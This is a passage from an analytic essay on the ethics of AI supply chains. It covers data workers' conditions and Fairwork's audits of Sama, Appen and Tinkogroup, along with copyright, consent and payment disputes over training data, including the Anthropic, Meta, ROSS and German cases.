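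These accounts make it plausible that AI work can injure people in the same way, but they don't show how often it does. The Kenyan survey doesn't show this either, because half of its respondents did content moderation and respondents weren't asked whether the graphic material came from a social network or an AI project. The two jobs also overlap, since a moderator's decisions can become training data for an automatic filter. Labeling traffic signs probably carries little risk of trauma, while sorting images of abuse for a filter is much the same job as moderation. An employer should be able to tell which tasks are dangerous before assigning them.

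### Are these good jobs by local standards?

The defence of data work is stronger than the monthly wages suggest. Scale AI says it pays at least the minimum wage wherever it operates, and Egyptian data workers' average hourly pay is above the national average. Good alternatives are often scarce. Wilson and colleagues cite an unemployment rate of 67% for Kenyans aged 15 to 34, though a figure that high probably includes people who aren't looking for work. Many workers also want the jobs. Egyptian workers' main reason for doing data work was money, but some also preferred working from home. Pidoux and colleagues stress that the moderators they worked with object to their conditions, not to the work itself.

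Some of these claims are disputed. According to the AFP story in Dawn, Remotasks, a Scale subsidiary, pays about one cent for tasks that can take hours, which Kanyugi likens to "modern slavery". Fairwork gave Remotasks no points for pay, though it credited the platform with starting to pay for time spent loading and reviewing tasks. Scale's claim may be true only for the hours it counts, which could be fewer than the hours people work.

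Data workers may accept unfair terms because they have no alternative. The Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers study their own workplaces, published Roukaya al-Hammada's report on Syrian refugees in Lebanon, "If I Had Another Job, I Would Not Accept Data Annotation Tasks". A defender can take the title as proof that the work leaves refugees better off, which is where the non-worseness argument begins, but it also shows how little bargaining power they have.

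Workers' organisations want to keep these jobs and improve them. Asia is secretary general and Kanyugi vice-president of the Data Labelers Association in Nairobi, which had about 800 members in late 2025. The association asks for higher pay, mental health care, benefits and an end to harsh confidentiality agreements. AWU-CWA and TechEquity ask AI companies and their contractors to let workers organise and bargain without fear of breaching confidentiality agreements.

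Developers could probably afford to pay data workers more. Doubling the pay of 10,000 people who earn $250 a month would cost $30 million a year, less than Mercor pays its contractors in eight days. The money would have to come from the developer, because an outsourcing firm that raised wages on its own might lose its contracts to a cheaper rival. Workers still have some reason to worry that clients will leave. Remotasks closed thousands of accounts in African countries in March 2024, according to the Data Workers' Inquiry.

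### Whether automation is shrinking the work

Total spending on data work is still rising. Alyanak and colleagues cite an estimate that the market for collecting and labelling data grew from $2.22 billion in 2022 to $3.77 billion in 2024. Mercor's daily payments rose from about $2 million in January 2026 to more than $4 million in August. It reported 30,000 contractors both times, so the extra money may be going more to better-paid people and longer hours than to additional workers.

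Developers need people most where a computer can't check the answer. Software can test whether a program runs, so a model can learn a good deal of programming by trial and error. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers pay professionals to define what a good one looks like. These jobs may end once a model can meet that definition, but Longreads, introducing a feature by the journalist Josh Dzieza, suggests that the number of people doing data work may keep growing. In the American survey, 36% of respondents believed they were training AI to do their own jobs.

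There is little evidence on whether automation is replacing simple labelling work. Spending could rise while the number of labellers falls, and none of these studies counts labellers from year to year. The closure of the African Remotasks accounts isn't clear evidence of automation, since a company can leave a region for many reasons. If simple labelling does disappear, education alone may not get people into the better-paid work. Sixty percent of the Egyptian workers have a science or technical degree, but four fifths of Mercor's contractors live in the United States.

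## Labour audits and the case of Sama

A developer that wants its data workers treated well must first find out how its suppliers treat them. It could rely on an audit, in which an outsider checks a company's practice against a stated standard. Sama, the outsourcing firm in Nairobi, is a good test of how much an audit can achieve. It marketed itself as the ethical choice, asked researchers to assess it and promised to improve, and the same researchers assessed it again two years later.

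### How Fairwork scores an outsourcing firm

The researchers came from Fairwork, a project that also rates online platforms. Fairwork scores outsourcing firms on five principles, each worth up to two points, and a firm can earn the second point for a principle only if it has earned the first.

| Principle | First point | Second point |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | The legal minimum wage for all hours worked | A living wage |
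| Conditions | Protection from the risks of the job | Paid leave and help with health care |
| Contracts | Clear terms that can last as long as the project | The option of a permanent job after three years, and redundancy pay |
| Management | No bullying, and no penalty for complaining | Limits on monitoring, and a way to appeal against automated decisions |
| Representation | Freedom to organise | A recognised union, or a real say in running the company |

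A firm that pays good salaries but leaves some overtime unpaid can therefore get nothing for pay.

Fairwork reads the firm's documents, questions its managers and interviews workers in confidence for about an hour each. Outside reviewers score the evidence separately, and then everyone agrees on a provisional score. The firm sees this score and can send more evidence or change its policies before the score becomes final.

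As in the platform ratings, a missing point means that compliance is unproven, not that the firm broke the standard. The interviewees aren't a representative sample, so their accounts can show that a written rule is failing in practice but not how many people are affected.

Showing firms their provisional scores gives managers a reason to fix problems while the researchers are still asking about them. It also lets firms raise their scores by writing new policies, which costs much less than carrying them out.

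### Sama's promises

Sama began in 2008 as a social enterprise that offered digital work to people in poor communities. By 2025 it had more than 3,000 workers in Kenya and about 300 in Uganda. It also had B Corporation status, which the non-profit B Lab gives to companies that meet its social and environmental standards.

In 2023 Sama invited Fairwork to assess it, and at first scored 0 out of 10. Workers described a culture of fear, with bullying, favouritism and sexual harassment. Many were on short rolling contracts. Sama responded with 24 changes and commitments, which raised its score to 5. It earned both available points for pay, both for conditions and one for contracts. Buyers had seen no sign of these problems in B Lab's label. At the time, B Lab certified companies on their total score across several areas, so good work in the community could make up for poor treatment of staff.

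The follow-up ended in October 2025 with a score of 3. Fairwork couldn't confirm that Sama had carried out seven of the 24 commitments, and Sama still hadn't made one-year contracts the default, as it had promised. Sama lost its points for a living wage and for paid leave, which its casual workers didn't get.

Sama's score fell mainly because the researchers gave credit for promises in 2023 but wanted to see results in 2025. The lower score doesn't show that conditions got worse, and some had improved. Sama now matched contracts to the length of projects and had stopped monitoring workers' screens. The researchers didn't apply the stricter standard fully, however. Workers said that compulsory meetings and the correction of rejected tasks could fall outside paid hours. The researchers let Sama keep the minimum-wage point after it rewrote its overtime policy to cover this work, without waiting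 for payslips to show that workers were paid for it.

Sama and Fairwork also disagreed about what a living wage is. Although Sama said it followed the Anker method, a standard way of estimating the cost of a basic but decent life for a worker and her family, it left dependants out of the food costs. Suppose a family with one earner needs $120 a month for food, including $40 for the earner herself, and $160 for everything else. The living wage is then $280, but counting only her own food lowers it to $200. In August 2025 Sama raised its lowest Kenyan salary by about 2%, to 30,805 shillings ($238) a month, which was still below independent estimates that include dependants. A firm that can't afford to pay a living wage shouldn't claim that it does.

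The interviews suggest that insecurity did as much harm as low pay. Sama gave nobody a permanent contract, even after several years. When a contract ran out, Sama could "bench" the worker, who then waited for a new one without wages or benefits. Workers told Fairwork that fear of this made them work longer hours and kept them quiet. Sama had adopted a policy allowing them to join a union, but one worker said that management answered requests for higher pay or shorter hours with "You have a choice; you can quit." Sama scored zero for both management and representation. If exploitation is a matter of power, as Vrousalis argues, these scores are more serious than the dispute over food costs.

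Sama could object, probably fairly, that the researchers heard from its angriest workers. It agreed to take part in the follow-up but refused access to its offices and wouldn't approve a survey of all staff, which could have tested that objection. Fairwork had to recruit through unions, academics and social media instead, and interviewed 32 of the several dozen people who came forward.

### Appen and Tinkogroup

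Appen, whose online platform scored 3 in the platform ratings, was more open about its centre in the Philippines, which employed about 1,400 data workers. It hosted a site visit and emailed staff a survey invitation. Fairwork (2025) received 129 responses, held 14 interviews and gave the centre 4 out of 10.

Some Appen projects measure "tool time", the hours a worker spends submitting tasks, and count her as idle after two minutes without activity. One annotator said she and her colleagues click each other's mice so that they can go to the toilet. When a client has no work, Appen puts people on "mandatory time off" without pay. Managers said this usually lasts no more than a week, but the same annotator had waited for months. Appen made 15 changes during the assessment, including setting up a staff forum with elected leaders and deleting a clause that let it collect data on trade union membership.

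Appen, which pays about $278 a month, also disputed the living wage benchmark, arguing that the figure from the IBON Foundation, a Philippine research group, covers a whole family's needs and so shouldn't apply to one person's wage. IBON advised applying it to each earner, because nobody can estimate how many people in every family work. Appen was partly right, since many families have two earners and the Anker method allows for that. It is harder to dispute the survey of its workers, in which 57% said they worried always or most of the time about covering their living costs.

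The one-point gap between Appen and Sama is close to meaningless, so a buyer should read the separate results and ignore the total. Sama passed on safety and contracts, where Appen failed, but Appen earned both points for management. The evidence was also gathered differently, as Appen's managers helped circulate the invitation, while Sama's interviewees came largely through unions and campaigners.

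Fairwork's *AI Supply Chain Evaluation* (2026) covers a much smaller firm, Tinkogroup, which has about 55 contractors, mostly in Ukraine. Twenty-three answered a survey and eight gave interviews. The contractors earn about $387 a month on average, roughly twice the national minimum but below living-wage estimates for their cities. They have no paid leave and no collective body representing them, though most found managers supportive and the researchers saw no sign that anyone suffered for complaining. Tinkogroup made 15 changes, including a written right to refuse distressing tasks.

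The evaluation gives Tinkogroup no score. Fairwork now holds that a published evaluation needn't disclose a score, although in the same document it credits public scores with creating accountability. This is a step backwards, because buyers can no longer easily compare Tinkogroup with its rivals or with its own performance in two years' time.

All of these firms rewrote their policies quickly, but none could show that it paid a living wage. A firm can adopt an anti-harassment policy on its own, but a large pay rise usually depends on what its clients will pay.

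Fairwork's *Certification Pathways* aims to involve those clients by certifying companies at the top of the supply chain, which agree to write labour standards into their contracts with suppliers. A company gets the "Onboard" badge once the researchers have assessed its risks and helped it plan improvements, and the "Endorsed" badge after follow-up audits. The risk report is confidential, and the client helps to decide what to publish. That may persuade nervous companies to take part, but an Onboard badge could easily mislead customers, since it shows that a company has a plan, not that any worker is better off.

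### The smart glasses and the end of the contract

In February 2026, Sama workers told two Swedish newspapers about the recordings they had been labelling for Meta, which came from the camera in its Ray-Ban smart glasses. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract* recounts that the workers had watched people having sex, undressing and using the toilet. Some clips showed bank details. The workers could see faces, and couldn't refuse the work without risking their jobs. Fairwork had given Sama the point for safe conditions four months earlier.

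Meta ended the contract less than two months after the story appeared. On 16 April, after failing to persuade Meta to keep the work in Nairobi, Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 people there, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). They had six days' notice. Sama said only that "a significant number" of them were on the cancelled work (TechMoran, *Sama to Lay Off Over 1,100 Workers in Nairobi*), so some may never have seen the footage.

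Meta said that Sama didn't meet its standards, but wouldn't say which ones. Sama said it was surprised and that nobody had told it of any failure. Sama's country lead was milder in TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*, describing changes in clients' programmes as standard in the industry. Naftali Wambalo of the Africa Tech Workers Movement said Meta was punishing the workers for talking. The Next Web reports that Meta didn't respond to this claim.

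The timing supports Wambalo's suspicion but doesn't prove it. Meta may have dropped Sama because private footage had become a public embarrassment, rather than to punish anyone. The motive made little difference to the workers, and people who had never spoken to a journalist lost their jobs too. Dropping Sama protected Meta's reputation but didn't help the people who had watched the footage. Even if Sama had fallen short, Meta could have named the problem, given the company time to fix it and paid for safeguards.

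It also showed other data workers that speaking up can lead to a thousand colleagues losing their jobs. Sama's dependence on this client had affected organising before. According to *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026), Daniel Motaung led an attempt to unionise Sama's Facebook moderators in 2019, and his dismissal letter said he had put the relationship with Facebook at great risk. Sama says it fired him for bullying and coercing colleagues.

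Fairwork tightened its standards in November 2025, too late to affect its scores for Sama and Appen. Under the new standards, confidentiality agreements must not stop workers from reporting safety concerns, seeking support or organising. This would protect a worker who told a union that the footage was distressing, but probably not one who told a newspaper what Meta's customers had recorded. Some secrecy is justified because the people in the clips have a strong interest in privacy. But workers can describe a practice without identifying anyone, and the public learned how Meta handled this footage because some workers did so.

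The official response has mostly concerned privacy. Britain's data regulator wrote to Meta asking for information, Kenya's announced an investigation, and an American law firm filed a class action accusing Meta of false advertising about the glasses. These actions could help wearers and the third parties they filmed, but none would get the annotators their jobs back.

On 9 November, Perrigo reported in TIME that Sama was winding down and selling its assets (*Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, 2026). Former workers have several outstanding claims, many of them about the Facebook moderation that Sama gave up in March 2023. One suit seeks about $28 million (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). More than 100 former workers are seeking redress over what they call exploitative conditions (Nabiswa, *Outsourcing boom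 faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*).

A company in liquidation often can't pay everything it owes, so workers who win against Sama may collect little. Meta's responsibility therefore matters more, and the moderators' cases are testing whether it can disclaim that responsibility because it never formally employed them. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the Oversight Lab, a human rights group, is calling for compensation, investigations and tighter rules on outsourcing.

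### Did the jobs help?

Sama was a pioneer of "impact sourcing", which means giving outsourced work to disadvantaged people to reduce poverty. In 2013 the Rockefeller Foundation pledged nearly $100 million to a programme for digital jobs in Africa, partly to expand this kind of outsourcing.

There is good evidence that the jobs helped. David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar ran a randomised trial with 1,115 young people in Nairobi who had applied for Sama's training. Vota reports that those given the training and a referral to a job at Sama earned 37% more per month than the comparison group, and women earned 60% more. Not everyone with a referral will have taken a job, so the gain for those who did was probably larger. People who got only the training were no better off after two and a half years.

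The trial also shows why a firm's own figures need checking. Sama said at a New York event in 2017 that its workers' incomes rose fourfold in four years. That figure and the trial's cover different periods, but much of the gap between them probably arises because young people tend to earn more as they get older. Only a comparison group can separate that growth from Sama's effect. When outside analysts examined Sama's evidence in 2016, they found that just 32% of the former workers it sampled had completed its follow-up survey.

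*The poverty of ethical AI*, a 2023 paper by James Muldoon and colleagues, is much more critical. They visited three of Sama's centres in Kenya and Uganda and found low wages, insecure contracts, harassment and strict discipline. They argue that competition pushes a firm like Sama to limit its social benefits to protect its profits, and that only organised workers, campaigners or regulators can counter this pressure. Mark Graham co-wrote both this paper and Fairwork's 2025 assessment, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

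The trial and the critique can both be right, because the trial compared a job at Sama with whatever else young people in Nairobi could find, while Muldoon and colleagues compared it with a decent job. Faraci pointed to this gap in his reply to the non-worseness argument, where he argued that a deal can leave someone better off and still be unfair.

Neither study examined what would happen if the main client left. Vota, who admits he believed in the model himself, notes that workers in the trial left Sama one at a time, while the firm was hiring for a big contract. Many seem to have kept their higher earnings after leaving. Nobody knows whether workers can do the same when 1,108 people with the same skills look for work in the same month. Workers can also be hurt when a firm gives up harmful work. When Sama dropped its OpenAI contract in 2022, most of the roughly three dozen people on it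 moved to lower-paid projects and the rest lost their jobs.

### What happened in garment factories

Clothing brands have relied on factory audits since the 1990s, with discouraging results. In August 2012 Ali Enterprises, a factory in Karachi, obtained a respected certificate for working conditions. A few weeks later, a fire there killed more than 250 people, many of them trapped behind barred windows and locked exits. Auditors had also visited factories in Rana Plaza, the building near Dhaka that collapsed in April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, but they hadn't checked whether the building was sound. These audits are usually short, and the factory or the brand pays for them. A factory can lose orders after a bad result, so managers have a strong reason to hide problems and workers have some reason to help them.

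After the collapse, unions and clothing brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and the agreement covered about 1,600 factories. Independent engineers inspected the buildings and published their findings. Brands had to make sure suppliers could afford the repairs, and promised to keep buying from Bangladesh for at least two years. Workers could refuse to enter a dangerous building, and were to keep their pay for up to six months if their factory closed for repairs. Most unusually, unions could take a brand to binding arbitration. They did so twice, and in 2018 one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million.

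Within about six years, factories had fixed around 90% of the hazards found in the first inspections. The Accord's legal force may not fully explain this, because a rival programme run by North American brands gave unions no such power and reported a similar rate of repairs, though the two programmes shared many factories. The Accord also did not cover wages, and checking a fire door is much easier than finding out whether workers are afraid to complain.

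Still, several of its terms address what went wrong at Sama. A developer bound by a similar agreement couldn't simply leave when it learned of problems at a supplier. It would have to help pay for the remedy and support the workers in the meantime, and their union could enforce this without the developer's cooperation. But data work is easier to move than a garment factory. If the agreement covered only Kenya, a developer could send its next project to another country, so it would have to apply wherever the developer buys data work.

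## Consent and payment for training data

Unlike Sama's data workers, most of the people whose writing and pictures are used to train a model never signed a contract, and many never learn that a developer used their work.

### How developers build a training set

Most of the training text comes from web crawlers, programs that download a page, follow its links and repeat the process, often billions of times. Some developers run their own crawlers, and many also use Common Crawl, a non-profit's free archive of web pages. Filtering removes menus, advertisements and spam, so only a fraction of the crawl reaches the model.

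Developers also want books, which are longer and better edited than most web pages. Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* found that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, downloaded at least five million copies of books from Library Genesis in 2021 and at least two million from another collection in 2022, knowing that both collections were pirated. Anthropic also bought and scanned printed books. Meta used similar "shadow libraries" to train its Llama models, according to Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta’s Training of AI Models* (2025).

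Companies can also train on what their users write. In May 2025 Meta began training AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in the European Union, who could object by filling in a form. Some business customers choose a supplier based on whether it will train on their data. An engineering manager in LeadDev's *Ethics are being forgotten as the AI race heats up* (2025) says his firm uses Google's Gemini because he is confident that Google won't train on the firm's data.

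A developer could ask a website for permission before crawling it, a copyright owner before keeping a work, or its own users before collecting their posts. Asking users is easy, because the company already has an account for each of them. Getting consent for web pages is much harder, because a single news page may contain a freelance photographer's picture, a reader's comment and the name of a crime victim, and the newspaper can't consent for all of them. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, points out in Techdirt that the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of copyrighted works to check against.

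### Why removal after training is hard

Training on a text slightly changes a huge number of the model's values rather than storing the text in a separate file, and later texts change the same values again. Deleting a novel from the training set therefore doesn't change the finished model. The only sure way to remove the novel's influence is to train the model again without it, which costs about as much as the first time.

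Researchers are working on "unlearning", which adjusts a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on a text. This costs less than retraining the model, but it can damage related knowledge, and it is hard to prove that nothing of the text remains. Developers can also suppress the text. Goodwin notes that Meta trained Llama further to stop it from repeating certain passages, which makes them harder to extract but may not erase them. If a developer has released a model for download, everyone who downloaded the old version can keep it. A person who withdraws consent can therefore usually keep her work out of the next model but can't remove it from the current one.

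### Robots.txt and the cost of crawlers

A website's owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers, by name, to avoid certain pages. A newspaper can use it to allow Google's search crawler and disallow OpenAI's.

A robots.txt file is only a request, which a crawler can ignore or evade by giving a false name. The site's owner also has to know which crawlers to list. Whoever runs the site controls the file, and that may not be the author of the work. A novelist can't edit the robots.txt of a pirate library, and changing the file doesn't affect copies that crawlers have already taken. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, is working on more precise consent signals, but these would still work only if crawlers obeyed them.

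Crawlers can also burden the sites they visit. The web developer's blog hidde.blog lists several examples from early 2025. Traffic to Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, rose by 50% as crawlers downloaded its images. Drew DeVault, who runs the code-hosting service SourceHut, said he spent between 20% and 100% of his working time in a given week fending off aggressive crawlers. These are complaints from badly affected sites, so they don't show how much crawlers burden a typical site.

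Large sites save money by keeping copies of popular pages on servers near their readers. They fetch rarely read pages from a central data centre, which costs more. People mostly read the popular pages, but crawlers try to download everything, so more of their requests go to the data centre.

Wikipedia's licence lets anyone reuse its text with attribution, so the main problem is the cost to Wikimedia, a charity, of delivering the data, rather than copying without permission. Developers could avoid most of this harm by crawling more slowly or using the bulk downloads that Wikimedia already provides. Those who do neither fail even Bowman's lenient version of the no-harm test, because they have a nearly harmless alternative.

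### What American courts have decided

American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it the defendant copied and the effect on the work's market. A use with a new purpose, which lawyers call "transformative", is more likely to qualify.

In June 2025, two judges of the same federal court in California ruled for AI developers within days of each other, for different reasons. One of them, Judge Alsup, held that training Claude on books was "exceedingly transformative" and a fair use, and that scanning books Anthropic had bought was also fair use, according to his summary in Barry Sookman's *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use* (2025). But he held that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies. Passages in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary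 judgment to Anthropic* (2025) show that Anthropic kept some of those copies even after deciding never to use them for training again.

Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 for each of the 482,460 listed books before lawyers' fees and costs. The judge noted in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) that this is about four times the $750 that courts most often award. Authors often have to share the money with their publishers. The settlement doesn't license future training, and authors can still sue over what Claude writes. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) explains that payments can't go out until the time for appeals has run out.

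The other judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta against thirteen authors but made clear that he wasn't approving of what it had done. He thought training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, but wrote that the plaintiffs had "made the wrong arguments" (quoted in Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors’ Revenge*). The case was still active in August 2026, according to the National Law Review.

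The first appeal court to rule on AI training ruled against the developer. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that has since closed, wanted to build a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, which belongs to Thomson Reuters. It asked for a licence and was refused (Skadden, *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case*, 2025). It then hired a company to write about 25,000 practice questions with graded answers. The writers based thousands of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law, and the trial court found that they had copied 2,243 headnotes. On 29 September 2026, in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held for a Third Circuit panel that the copying was not fair use, because ROSS used the headnotes for a very similar purpose and meant to compete directly with Westlaw.

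ROSS's tool only found passages in existing judgments and did not generate text, so the ruling may not extend to chatbots. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), law professor Matthew Sag had criticised the trial judge for treating ROSS differently from plagiarism detectors and other software that copies text only to analyse it. ROSS has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel "asked the wrong question" at every turn, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

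The largest case, which combines about a dozen suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, is still open before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. The plaintiffs include the Authors Guild and the New York Times. In September both sides asked Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial, and in November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. Writers' groups are on both sides, with PEN America backing the plaintiffs and Authors Alliance backing OpenAI (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*).

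### Europe's opt-out rule

Under a 2019 European Union directive, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for "text and data mining", meaning automated analysis, unless the owner has reserved the right. For material online, the owner must make this reservation in a form that software can read. Research organisations may copy even if the owner objects. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations.

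Two German rulings in late 2025 tested the rule. In the December ruling, a Hamburg appeal court decided against the photographer Robert Kneschke, whose picture was in a free data set made by the non-profit LAION. The agency that displayed the picture had banned automated copying in its terms of use, but the court held that the ban, written in ordinary English, wasn't machine-readable when LAION made its copy in 2021. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's highest civil court.

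A Munich court had ruled against OpenAI a month earlier. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, showed that simple requests made ChatGPT reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known songs. The court held that the model itself contained copies of the lyrics and that the mining exception didn't cover them. This judgment was also open to appeal.

In Britain, a High Court judge reached a different view of what a model contains. Getty Images had sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, but dropped its main claim about training because it couldn't show that the training had taken place in Britain. In November 2025 the judge rejected Getty's remaining copyright claim, ruling that a model that doesn't store pictures isn't a copy of them. In December she gave Getty permission to appeal.

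The two courts applied different laws to different evidence. ChatGPT reproduced song lyrics nearly word for word, but most training material does not reappear this way. Even for one model, there may be no single answer to whether it contains its training data.

### Copying without permission

A novelist can stop a studio from filming her book, however good the film would be. Many critics of AI think she should have the same control over whether her book is used to train AI. LeadDev's article describes a freelance programmer, Jared White, who turns down work that requires generative AI, partly because AI developers scraped their training data without consent.

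Developers reply that anyone may read a published book, learn from it and write another. Copyright protects an author's wording but not her ideas, facts or style. Judge Alsup accepted this comparison and said the authors' complaint was like objecting to schoolchildren being taught to write well.

The comparison with a human reader covers only part of what developers do. Readers normally buy or borrow books, while Anthropic and Meta took pirated copies. Readers also don't make a complete copy first, and they seldom memorise whole passages. A model can produce thousands of books in a day, whereas a reader might write a few in a lifetime. We leave readers free partly because people need to read to think for themselves. A company training a product has no such need, though its users may benefit. The comparison is a good answer to an author who objects only because a model learned from her style,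 but it doesn't excuse piracy or a model that repeats her chapters.

### No payment

Developers pay for chips, electricity and engineers, so it seems unfair that they pay nothing for the writing that makes their models useful. They sometimes respond that they have no alternative. According to hidde.blog, OpenAI told a British parliamentary committee that it can't train its models without copyrighted material. This shows that the material is valuable, which is a reason to pay for it.

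A better reply is that authors aren't entitled to be paid for every benefit others get from their work. According to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend, Alsup held that copyright doesn't entitle authors to a market in training licences. Chhabria, at the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025), called it "ridiculous" to suggest that rulings against developers would stop the technology. He wrote that developers will find a way to pay for the books if they need them badly enough.

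Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) objects that organising such payments might cost too much. The Anthropic settlement offers some evidence. Its administrator used publishers' records, authors' groups and Amazon to get notices to people connected with 99.5% of the listed books, and owners claimed 91.3% of them. The expected cost was about $15 million, or $31 a book, which is very little compared with a payment of $3,000 but far too much if a fair fee is $5. These books were also unusually easy to trace because each had a standard catalogue number and a copyright registration, which forum posts lack.

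### Competition from the model

In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Judge Chhabria thought the plaintiffs had missed their best argument, market dilution. A model trained on romance novels can write vast numbers of new ones, which together may take readers from the originals even if none copies a sentence. He noted that the harm would vary with the type of work. He also called Judge Alsup's comparison of training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write inapt, because schoolchildren can't produce competing books on that scale.

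The reply is that competition is normally legal and good for readers, and nobody has to compensate a novelist when a rival writes a better book. There was also little evidence of damage. According to the Mass Law Blog, Meta produced data showing no effect on the thirteen authors' sales, while the authors relied mainly on press reports of AI novels flooding Amazon. Future plaintiffs will need to show that a particular model produces competing books in large numbers and that readers choose them.

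Requiring consent wouldn't protect writers from competition with AI. Suppose 90% of romance writers license their books and one writer refuses. The model will probably write romances just as well without her books, and she will face the same competition without receiving a license fee. Her main complaint is about the model's effect on her trade, and translators and illustrators whose work no developer copied share it. They all need help with lost income more than control over their old work.

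### Personal information

Copyright does not protect a woman whose ex-husband describes her illness on a public forum. He wrote the post, so he owns the copyright. A developer could license every post on the forum, pay every author and still use her medical history without asking her.

Developers can reply that the post was already public, that models mostly learn general patterns, and that a model trained on text without names couldn't answer questions about history. Most personal details probably can't be recovered from a model, but some can. In 2020 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to repeat a real person's name, phone number and address. The woman can also reasonably complain that the context changed when a company took the post, which a few dozen people read in 2009, and copied it into a product for millions.

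European data protection law doesn't always require consent. A company may rely on its "legitimate interests" if these outweigh the interests of the people concerned, and a court in Cologne refused to block Meta's training on public posts in May 2025. People can ask a company to delete their data, but this is hard to do once a model has been trained. Filtering out health records, addresses and children's details before training helps them more than a right to complain afterwards.

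### Four ways to ask or pay

| Scheme | Who must act | Who gets paid | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | The developer asks each owner | Owners who sign | Authors too obscure to be worth a contract |
| Opt-out | The owner objects | Nobody, unless the objection leads to a deal | People who don't know, or whose work is on someone else's site |
| Collective licence | A society negotiates for many authors | Its members, and sometimes others | Authors in fields with no society |
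| Levy | The government taxes developers or their products | Anyone the fund's rules recognise | Anyone who wanted to refuse |

Opt-in consent shows authors the most respect, and the talent agency CAA and the Human Consent Foundation argue in the OpenAI case that training licences are workable. Its main drawback is the power it gives to owners of large collections. Thomson Reuters could refuse to license its headnotes to ROSS because it didn't want a competitor, and it trained its own AI search tool on them. Large developers can also afford licences that a start-up can't.

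An opt-out system requires little effort from developers and leaves the work of objecting to the people who know least about how their material is being used. Kneschke's case shows how easily an objection can fail, even though anyone who read the agency's terms would have understood them.

Collective licences, which Bray had in mind when he pointed to the music industry, avoid millions of separate negotiations, but someone must decide how to divide the money. The same problem arises with a levy, which many European countries already charge on devices that people use to copy music and films. If a developer with sales of $20 billion a year paid 2% into a fund, that would raise $400 million, or $40 each for ten million authors. If the fund instead paid authors in proportion to their own sales, famous writers would get most of the money. Neither result would replace a lost income, and $40 would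 do little to compensate someone who wanted to refuse.

A collective licence that authors can opt out of looks like the best compromise for published books, because it pays authors who have never heard of the scheme and still lets others refuse. It suits private messages badly, because their value to the sender has little to do with money. Developers should ask senders' permission before training on them.

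### Lawful, harmful and unfair

If one developer buys a second-hand novel for $5 and trains on a scan of it, and another trains on a pirated copy, then on Alsup's reasoning the first has acted lawfully and the second may owe thousands of dollars. Yet the author has earned nothing from either, and if the two models compete with her, they do so equally. Piracy is still worse in general, because it can replace a sale and rewards the people who run pirate libraries. But an author who thinks the training itself was unfair has much the same grievance against both developers.

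The law can also forbid copying that hurts nobody. A developer that copies a 1970s repair manual may infringe a copyright that heirs own without knowing it. The heirs lose no sales, and the developer has no one it can ask for permission. Under the compensation test, the developer owes them little or nothing, though it should pay if they come forward.

The size of a legal award also does not measure the wrong. Anthropic's settlement covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office in time. Two Italian publishers were among those who asked the court to widen the list, but it refused. They keep their right to sue, but a writer whose publisher never registered her book gets none of the $1.5 billion, even if Anthropic took it from the same pirate library on the same day as a book the settlement covered.

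## Models built under stricter rules

OpenAI claims that it can't train its models without copyrighted material. One test of that claim is whether other developers have managed without it. A few teams, mostly at universities and small companies, have each trained models under a rule that large developers don't follow. Each team's work shows that a developer can follow that rule, at least for models of the size and quality the team reached.

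### Text that anyone may reuse

The strictest rule for web and library text is to use only works that are out of copyright or whose owners let anyone reuse them. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, collected eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including research papers, court judgments, old books, code and YouTube transcripts. They accepted only licences that let anyone use, change and share a work for any purpose, which excludes Creative Commons licences that forbid commercial use or altered versions.

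The team's main difficulty was telling whether a licence was genuine, because people often repost others' work under free licences they have no right to grant. The team left out sources whose licence labels it didn't trust, picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand, and checked the 1,000 websites that supplied the most text. It also excluded text generated by other language models, because it isn't settled whether text from a model trained on unlicensed books can be freely licensed.

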